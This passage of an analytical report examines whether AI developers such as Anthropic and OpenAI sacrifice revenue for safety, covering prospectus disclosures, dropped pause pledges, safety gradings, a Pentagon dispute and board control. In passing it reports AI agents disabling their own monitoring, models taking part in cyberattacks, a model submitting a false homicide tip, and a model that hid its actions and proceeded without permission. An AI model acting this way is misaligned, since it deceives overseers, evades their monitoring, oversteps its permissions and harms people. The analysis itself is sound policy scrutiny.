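The law explains part of the difference. A prediction about swarms of agents that gave a date would be risky in a first prospectus, where forecasts get no special protection. Opinions are also risky, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an opinion in such a document can be misleading if the company doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. If Anthropic had put the chance of disaster at 25%, shareholders could have asked how it arrived at the figure. Reporting that other people are concerned is much safer because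 it is easy to prove.

Amodei is sometimes less alarming in public than his company is in the prospectus. In September, Anderson Cooper asked him on national television whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to So8res, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation, and the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Investors later got more information about the danger from the prospectus's risk section than viewers got from the interview. Anthropic had already submitted a draft of the prospectus to regulators before the interview, so Amodei may have been choosing his words with lawyers in mind, though he may also have found the question awkward for other reasons.

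The contrast goes back to June, when Anthropic confidentially filed its first draft. That same week, its research institute published "When AI Builds Itself", a paper recommending that the world keep the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares the two documents and says that the filing depends on AI development never stopping, even though the paper recommends having a way to stop it. It rejects the charge of hypocrisy, because one of Anthropic's safety positions had recently done the company real harm.

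That defence is reasonable, since a company can expect to keep growing and still want governments to be able to stop everyone in an emergency. But investors needed to know how Anthropic would behave if governments never created that option, and they couldn't learn that from the institute's paper.

### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

After reading Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary technical problem. He also thought Anthropic understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads the filing, Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

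The best reply to the first complaint is that lawyers would have written the sentence about humanity in much the same way even if the chief executive were deeply worried about extinction. Anthropic also didn't hide its leaders' views. Amodei's essays were public, and a spokesperson told City AM in September that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The prospectus includes a letter in which the founders say they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

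Legal caution is a less convincing reason for Anthropic to understate its willingness to pay for safety. The possible loss of billions of dollars in revenue would be material to shareholders, so the company's lawyers should have wanted a blunter warning to protect it if shareholders complained. A desire to reassure investors explains the understatement better, although Mowshowitz may also have expected a stronger statement than most readers would.

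Anthropic's actions partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint. The day before he made it, he credited the company with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifices. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that, about a month after the complaint, the company delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Anthropic was therefore willing to do more on its own than Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus. This reflects well on the company, but the prospectus looks worse because it had given people who bought shares in November some reason to expect fewer interruptions.

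### What the public would want to know

Chakravorti complains that Anthropic counts harm only when it might cost the company money. For example, the company warns that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage Anthropic's business through bad publicity and new regulation.

Chakravorti and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed and whether remedies exist. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on software, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic text. He found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in the prospectus and never mentions the loss of human skills.

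In Anthropic's defence, a prospectus is meant to inform people who are buying shares, and a company can't list every harm in its industry. None of Chakravorti's three examples involved Anthropic's products. The company also publishes model reports and a long risk report for readers who aren't investors, but those documents, like the safety frameworks, largely leave out ordinary harms to individuals. Police officials cited by ABC News said that in July an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a Philadelphia homicide investigation. A false tip could ruin an innocent person's life and cost shareholders almost nothing, so securities law gives a company little reason to discuss it.

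The second document Chakravorti wants is a "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic already has to produce something similar, because Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report at least every two years on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic has so far described its efforts more than its results.

A new document would have the same problems as the old ones unless legislators designed it carefully. It could easily become another essay if there were no penalties for false statements, but heavy penalties would lead lawyers to fill it with things that "may" or "could" happen. Legislators could avoid much of this by asking for facts, such as how many people a model has wrongly accused, how many complaints the company has received and how long it took to correct each error.

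### SpaceX, OpenAI and the larger companies

SpaceX, which owns xAI, used about 38 of the 277 main pages (14%) of its 2026 prospectus for risk factors, compared with Anthropic's 28%. In that section, it told investors that its Grok model's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried heightened risks, including misinformation and sexual images made without consent. SpaceX chose to sell these features and could remove them much more easily than Anthropic could remove a model's ability to help with biology.

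According to Mills, Anthropic is the first company in modern history to give such an extreme warning about existential risk in a listing document. If that is right, SpaceX told its investors nothing comparable, even though Elon Musk has put the chance of annihilation at about 20%. The law evidently did not force every AI developer to include a warning like Anthropic's, so the warning is slightly better evidence of sincerity than the earlier example suggests. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and internet access, so a warning about AI matters less to its investors than to Anthropic's.

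In the risk sections of their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta treated AI mainly as a source of legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Alphabet and Microsoft mentioned possible effects on human rights, privacy and employment, and Meta mentioned misinformation, bias and harmful content. Google DeepMind's safety framework already had thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so Alphabet's researchers were preparing for much worse harms than its annual report described to investors.

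This isn't necessarily dishonest. Alphabet is under less pressure to describe remote disasters because a danger has to be very large to be material to a company of its size, and because investors who sue over an annual report generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Alphabet became more specific once it had incidents to report, such as actions its agents took in testing without being asked.

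OpenAI has filed a confidential draft of its offering document, which lets regulators comment before the public sees it. The company must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. General warnings about superintelligence would reveal very little, since OpenAI's lawyers can now copy Anthropic's. The document's account of known incidents should be more informative. OpenAI has disclosed that its AI agents disabled their own monitoring, ABC News reported. After the Alphabet and Facebook rulings, OpenAI would take a considerable legal risk if it told investors only that this could happen.

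## What have companies done when safety cost them money?

Outsiders learn more about a company's motives when safety costs it money than when safety also brings in business. How much they learn depends on the net cost. Suppose a developer loses $200 million in sales by turning down a contract. If the refusal brings in $300 million from customers who admire it, a company that cared only about profit would have refused too. If it brings in only $50 million, the developer has given up $150 million for something other than profit.

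The relevant cost is the one the company expected when it made the decision. A refusal that could have ruined a company is strong evidence that the company takes safety seriously, even if its sales then go up.

Promises are harder to judge because they cost a company nothing until it has to keep them. A company can enjoy the reputation a promise brings for years, then withdraw the promise just before it becomes expensive. That doesn't prove the company was lying, since a sincere company may also find that keeping the promise would cost more or achieve less than it expected.

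### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made the industry's best-known promise to pause training if safety required it. The first version of its safety framework defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment that Anthropic would not train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards.

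Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise on February 24. Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a *TIME* story.

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training of any model at least as capable as the one that needs them, until the stricter security is in place | Delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match |
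| A rival is careless | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | No duty to delay |
| A foreign state might steal the most dangerous models | Anthropic must be able to protect them | Anthropic recommends this protection for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when a model comes out | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

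Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

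Anthropic argued more broadly that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reports. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

Competition and weak regulation are real problems, but they were not new in 2026. Anthropic had planned for them since October 2024, in a policy footnote that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It could have kept its promise and used that clause when necessary, but it would then have had to acknowledge publicly how dangerous the situation had become.

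Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the two policies for GovAI, a research organisation. They disliked the change at first but came to think that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one that Anthropic wouldn't follow. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger an expensive pause. Yet they think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report that the risk is unacceptable would not have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway. Losing that sign of danger seems to be the biggest drawback of the change, because the company's argument for being at the frontier depends partly on its ability to raise the alarm.

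Anthropic must delay a model if either of two conditions holds, and neither seems to at present. The first is clear evidence that no competitor is about to build a comparable model, but OpenAI came close to Mythos's hacking ability within about five weeks. The second is that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, but xAI has no procedure that connects a bad test result to a decision about release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic paused new releases in November 2026, apparently without being required to.

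The old promise had not yet cost Anthropic any money when the company dropped it, and the company kept all the safeguards it was already using. But keeping the promise could have become very expensive. A one-month delay to each new model might cost Anthropic up to $2 billion in a quarter, and protecting a model from a state's best hackers could easily take much longer than a month. Either a purely commercial motive or a sincere belief that pausing is useless unless other companies pause too would fully explain the change.

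The changelog makes the commercial explanation somewhat more plausible. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its security standard to exclude protection from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic reasonably argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. But both changes, like the one in 2026, made the policy cheaper to follow shortly before it would have become expensive.

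Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so it did not violate the policy's literal terms. But Williams and Freund say the company let people believe the promise was binding and failed to correct them. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anyone who joined Anthropic because of the promise has a fair complaint.

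### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

In an older dispute, critics say Amodei assured early investors and others that Anthropic would not push forward the state of the art in AI. Many employees deny that the company ever promised this, and any assurance may have been given only in conversation. The closest public statement is Anthropic's 2023 policy of generally not publishing research on capabilities, which isn't a promise to stay behind.

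In 2022 Anthropic did act as if it had made such a promise. It held back the first Claude for months, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. This may have been one of the most expensive safety decisions in the industry, since ChatGPT gained a lead among consumers that Claude has never overcome. But nobody knew in 2022 how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic probably expected to lose much less.

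By March 2024 Anthropic was advertising Claude 3 Opus as better than GPT-4 on most of the common tests. If the company had made the disputed promise, it was no longer keeping it. The dispute is weak evidence of dishonesty because the two sides rely mostly on memories of private conversations.

### OpenAI's clause and its 20%

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival. Critics saw this as OpenAI giving in to competition, but Anthropic had written a similar clause six months earlier, and Google DeepMind also takes other companies' models into account.

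Clauses like these let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's clause limits this effect by requiring it to stay more protective than the rival, as long as OpenAI applies that condition honestly. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has never used the clause, so it has saved no money from it.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised that work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after both of the team's leaders had resigned.

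The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it was smaller than it sounded. If the company's capacity later grew tenfold, 20% of the old amount would be 2% of the new one. OpenAI never explained how it would count the computing power, and the four years run until July 2027, so it could in theory still meet the pledge. On the available evidence, though, this is the clearest case of a developer failing to give safety work the resources it had promised. A commercial motive easily explains the failure, since chips were scarce and OpenAI needed them to serve paying ChatGPT customers.

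### Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral

Other developers have broken or withdrawn promises too, some of which would have cost very little to keep.

| Developer | Promise | What happened | Likely cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | In 2018, not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Removed the promise in February 2025 | Military contracts |
| Google | In 2023, to publish safety reports on significant new models | Made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing its model card in spring 2025, and called the early version experimental | A few weeks' delay, or a quicker report |
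| xAI | To share the results of its safety tests | Released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card | A few days' work |
| xAI | In a draft framework, specific capability thresholds | Removed them from the final version; Grok 4's cyber scores had already exceeded them | Possibly a delay to Grok 4 |
| Mistral | In 2024, to publish a safety framework | Has not published one | Staff time |

The entries on Grok 4 and Mistral come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Alibaba and DeepSeek did not break the 2024 pledge, but only because they never signed it, so this does not count in their favor.

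A company may reveal more about its priorities by breaking a promise that was easy to keep than by breaking one that was hard to keep. Anthropic could argue that a long pause would make it lose its place at the frontier, but xAI can't say the same about publishing a model card. That takes only a few days' work, so indifference explains skipping it better than commercial pressure does.

xAI's response to a scandal in January 2026 points the same way. After users had Grok generate sexual images of real people without their consent, the company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. A few days later, it blocked edits that undressed real people for everyone. Its first remedy gave users a new reason to subscribe, so it was the opposite of a costly signal.

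Google's earlier record is better. In 2018, after protests by its employees, it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. It also withdrew from the competition for a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. However, Google admitted it lacked some of the certifications the contract required, and Amazon was the favourite to win, so Google probably gave up much less than $10 billion. It has since returned to military work.

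Meta temporarily stopped teenagers from using its AI characters in January 2026. The company probably lost some of their time and attention but little direct revenue. Reuters had reported the previous summer that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and a trial over child safety was about to begin in New Mexico. A company with no concern for children might well have done the same on its lawyers' advice.

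### Two attempts to grade the companies

Two groups have tried to compare developers more systematically. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scored twelve published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

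Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. Companies could improve a lot by adopting what their rivals already do, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would get 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which makes it hard for outsiders to prove that any of them has accepted too much.

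The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' behaviour as well as their policies. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Five of the companies also answered a survey. The experts could choose how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Developer | SaferAI's score for its framework | The institute's grade for its framework | The institute's overall grade |
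|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Alibaba | – | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

The institute's reviewers say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification.

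Both exercises have serious limits. SaferAI scored only what companies wrote, so a company could do well by describing a bad process clearly or by making promises it then ignored. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Its score for Anthropic was based on the company's 2025 policy, from before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

The institute depends heavily on information that companies choose to publish, and cannot verify most of it. Its letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns about catastrophic risk. That could make the grades harsher for every company, but it wouldn't easily explain why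 Anthropic did better than xAI.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add whatever safeguards they need. Customers can also remove safeguards, though, and a company can publish both weights and a safety framework, as Meta has done.

Neither exercise measures what a company gave up for safety. A rich developer can get a better grade by hiring people to write longer reports, without delaying a model or losing a customer.

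### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same week it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic took one of the largest known commercial risks any developer has taken over a principle. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

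Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of someone's life. Officials replied that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use what they buy. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally applies to firms with ties to a foreign adversary.

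Anthropic sued and won a partial victory. In March a federal judge in California blocked Trump's order and the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on September 3, so Anthropic was still losing military business more than six months after its refusal.

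The contract was fairly small. Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February. The label was much more dangerous, because it could have stopped military contractors, including some of Anthropic's largest partners, from doing business with the company. Anthropic's executives told the court that the company might lose billions of dollars in 2026. The lawsuit gave them a reason to exaggerate, but even a 10% chance of losing $3 billion is an expected loss of $300 million, more than the contract's full value.

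The loss is hard to see in Anthropic's revenue, which roughly doubled by early April. Claude also reached the top of Apple's download charts within days, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. A profit-seeking company might have hoped for some of this goodwill, and Anthropic's managers probably considered what their own staff would think. But counting on enough new subscribers to make up for a fight with the US government would have been reckless when the company could simply have signed, so commercial motives explain the refusal poorly.

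The refusal is less informative about catastrophic risk. Anthropic was willing to sell to the armed forces for other purposes, and it did not permanently rule out autonomous weapons. It can also lose a customer and stay at the frontier, whereas a long pause would endanger its position there. This may be why the company risked billions of dollars over surveillance and weapons in the same week it withdrew its promise to stop training. It seems willing to give up a lot of revenue as long as it can keep up with its rivals.

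Anthropic had made a similar choice in September 2025, when it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control wherever they were based. It estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, a larger share of its sales then than the Pentagon contract was in 2026. But the ban also made it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers, so it protected Anthropic's business as well as American security.

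#### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks hours after the government acted against Anthropic. It said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit systems. It planned to enforce these limits by running the models only on its own cloud systems, keeping control of their safeguards, and involving employees with security clearance. The contract also referred to existing laws on surveillance and weapons.

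Critics told Axios that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. Within days, OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and Sam Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The change probably cost OpenAI very little, because the Pentagon accepted it and the contract went ahead.

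Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI's safeguards work as it says, because the work is classified. If they do, OpenAI protected the public about as well as Anthropic did and kept the business, but if not, it took money that Anthropic had turned down for good reason. Either way, Anthropic's refusal may have changed very little about what the armed forces can do with AI, since the Pentagon got a capable model within a day and xAI had already accepted use for any lawful purpose.

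### OpenAI's cancelled model

The best evidence of OpenAI's sincerity comes from August and September 2026. On August 7 it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, the model it was about to release. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The paused work included a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28 but kept some smaller runs paused.

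The large run therefore stopped for at most about three weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at first only to businesses, so that they could fix their security flaws. For the release, OpenAI isolated its systems more strictly, monitored everything the model did internally, and made the model harder for users to trick into helping with attacks. Under its framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development at the critical level until it had the right safeguards, and it roughly did so. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had criticised OpenAI for weakening its promises to pause.

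OpenAI also had a more self-interested reason to be careful. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had been involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and another attack could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model. Still, OpenAI was more cautious than Anthropic that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, had insisted a few days earlier that it did not need to slow down because its safety measures were good enough.

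On September 28 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, which many business customers want. However, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) that it was less honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

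OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so it went perhaps five or six weeks longer than planned without a new model. Over that period, its revenue was roughly $1 billion a month less than it had expected. If cancelling GPT-6.1 caused the whole shortfall, it cost OpenAI about $1.5 billion. The true cost is probably much lower, because customers showed little interest in GPT-6.2 and might have been just as unimpressed by GPT-6.1.

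A company that cared only about profit could also have cancelled this model. Both faults would have harmed customers, who can complain and leave, and one bad accident could have cost OpenAI more than a few weeks of slower growth. If OpenAI held back a popular model because it slightly increased the danger to people who weren't customers, that would be stronger evidence that it will give up money for safety.

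Companies regularly sell software with known defects, and OpenAI was under real pressure to release something because it was already losing money and preparing to sell shares. The decision is therefore moderately good evidence that its safety staff can stop a product. The delay did the public some good only if GPT-6.2 is more honest and asks permission more often, which outsiders can test now that it is on sale.

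### Budgets and staff

Safety spending would be a better measure than a few dramatic decisions, because a company has to pay for safety every year, with or without press attention. But developers publish very little about what they spend. The Future of Life Institute says they rarely disclose even their spending on protecting model weights from theft, so it has to judge them on other evidence.

The few available numbers measure different things. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that its security standard would require about 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related work, or 150 to 300 people in a company of 3,000. This is a substantial cost, but a company with no interest in public safety would also pay a lot to stop a competitor from stealing its most valuable product.

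The best-known count of OpenAI's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, who told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 were left. OpenAI would presumably count many more people, including those who prevent ordinary misuse. Both counts could be right, because neither the industry nor the law has a standard definition of safety staff.

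Grants to outside researchers are easier to count but tend to be small. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research. At its 2025 rate of spending, OpenAI would spend $10 million in less than three hours. The companies spend far more on their own researchers, so the fund is a poor measure of their total effort.

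Even an honest figure for safety spending could mislead, because so much research serves both safety and sales. A developer's safety budget might appear to be 3% or 30% of its research spending, depending on how it counts that work.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for its safety goals. All developers could go further and publish what they spend each year on making products reliable, on preventing misuse and theft, and on research into controlling more capable models. Each of the three figures should include people and computing power, and an outside auditor should check it. Reliability pays for itself and security partly does, so the figure for control research would be the closest thing to a regular costly signal. It would also have shown within a year whether OpenAI was keeping its promise of 20%.

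## Who inside a company can put safety before profit?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presumably agreed to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, since under the company's rules he, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Putting safety first is harder when the chief executive wants to release a model that the safety staff want to hold back. Directors, trustees, state officials and employees might then stop the release, but their power to do so varies widely between companies.

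### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter.

The law doesn't say how much weight each should get. A board's decision satisfies the requirement if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless the decision was so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not in itself count as a conflict. A board could release a risky model after reading the test results, or hold the same model back for a year, and either decision would be hard to challenge in court.

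Only shareholders can sue a board for failing to balance these interests, because under this law directors owe no legal duty to the public. In a private company, the people suing must own at least 2% of the shares. OpenAI was worth roughly $500 billion when it restructured in October 2025, so a 2% stake would have been worth about $10 billion. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% or $2 million of the shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, which many investment funds could easily buy. But a shareholder who sued for more caution would often be asking the court to reduce the company's profits, so such cases will probably be rare.

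The law requires the company to report regularly on public benefit, including objectives, standards and facts about its progress. But the company only has to give the report to shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws say otherwise.

So the law mostly permits caution rather than requiring it. Even that permission adds less than it seems to, because American courts rarely second-guess an ordinary company that delays a product. The permission matters more when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Elon Musk offered so much for the company in 2022 that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right one.

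### Anthropic's seven seats

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a second layer of protection that the company added. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its single special share, called Class T, lets it choose directors but gives it no part of the profits. Outsiders knew little about the trust's terms until recently. Four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, Bilanz complained in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, that the company had not disclosed them.

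The seven founders jointly hold another special share, Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute those votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

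Many reports say that the trust controls four of the seven seats on the board. Ortutay gives a more careful count.

| Seats | Who fills them | Who can block the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| Three | Other shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | Nobody, if the founders agree among themselves |
| One | The trust nominates a candidate | The board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control |

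Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on a nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, Anthropic is using an exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on its nominating committee. Each side can therefore count on choosing three directors but cannot choose a fourth without the other.

#### A disputed release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in March and has promised it to customers for April. The testers want three more months because the model sometimes hides what it is doing, but Dario Amodei wants to release it on time. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the company's safety framework gives the final decision to Amodei and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. If both choose to release it, the model comes out in April unless the board intervenes.

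The three directors chosen by the trust call a vote on a delay, and the three elected by shareholders oppose it.

| The seventh director | Votes for and against a delay | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the delay | 4–3 | The board orders management to wait |
| Opposes the delay | 3–4 | The model comes out in April |
| Has not been appointed | 3–3 | The motion fails, so the model comes out in April |

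The last case is quite realistic. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed one of the seats as vacant in early October. At that time, the company's rules also let the chief executive break a tie.

The trust could replace any of its three directors who wavered, but this would only secure votes it should already have had. It can't remove the seventh director without the nominating committee's consent. It also can't give orders to management, because the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily business, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

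If the delay won 4–3, the founders could still try to dissolve the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in this kind of dispute. Mowshowitz also concludes that the two groups together could overrule the trust. But a single founder who sided with the testers could block the dissolution.

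The trust has a direct veto only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger. Both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report. This protection is important because developers in a race will often be tempted to argue this way. But management writes the report and could avoid the veto by giving other reasons.

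But if Amodei wants the delay and investors want the model in April, the investors can do little except sell their shares, because public shareholders can't outvote the founders and the trust chooses most of the other directors. The structure does much more to protect a cautious chief executive from shareholders than to protect the public from a chief executive who isn't cautious.

Sharma suggests that boards ask what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. If Anthropic's revenue had stayed at its September level throughout the fourth quarter instead of growing by another 45%, the company would have lost about $5 billion in sales, equal to 4% of its cash, which it could afford. However, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a delay that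 led to a missed target could cost more than the lost sales.

#### The trustees

Four of the trust's five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs it, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Trustees need to know when a director is accepting a weak argument from management. They don't have to test models themselves to do this, but it is hard without much experience of AI.

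The founders helped choose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). So far there is no public record of the trust opposing management on a major decision. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, the directors chosen by the trust voted for the change, as did all the other directors.

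Outside shareholders would also struggle to enforce the trust agreement. To sue, they must hold 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. That stake would probably be worth around $100 billion, compared with the $2 million stake needed to sue over the balance of interests.

### OpenAI's foundation

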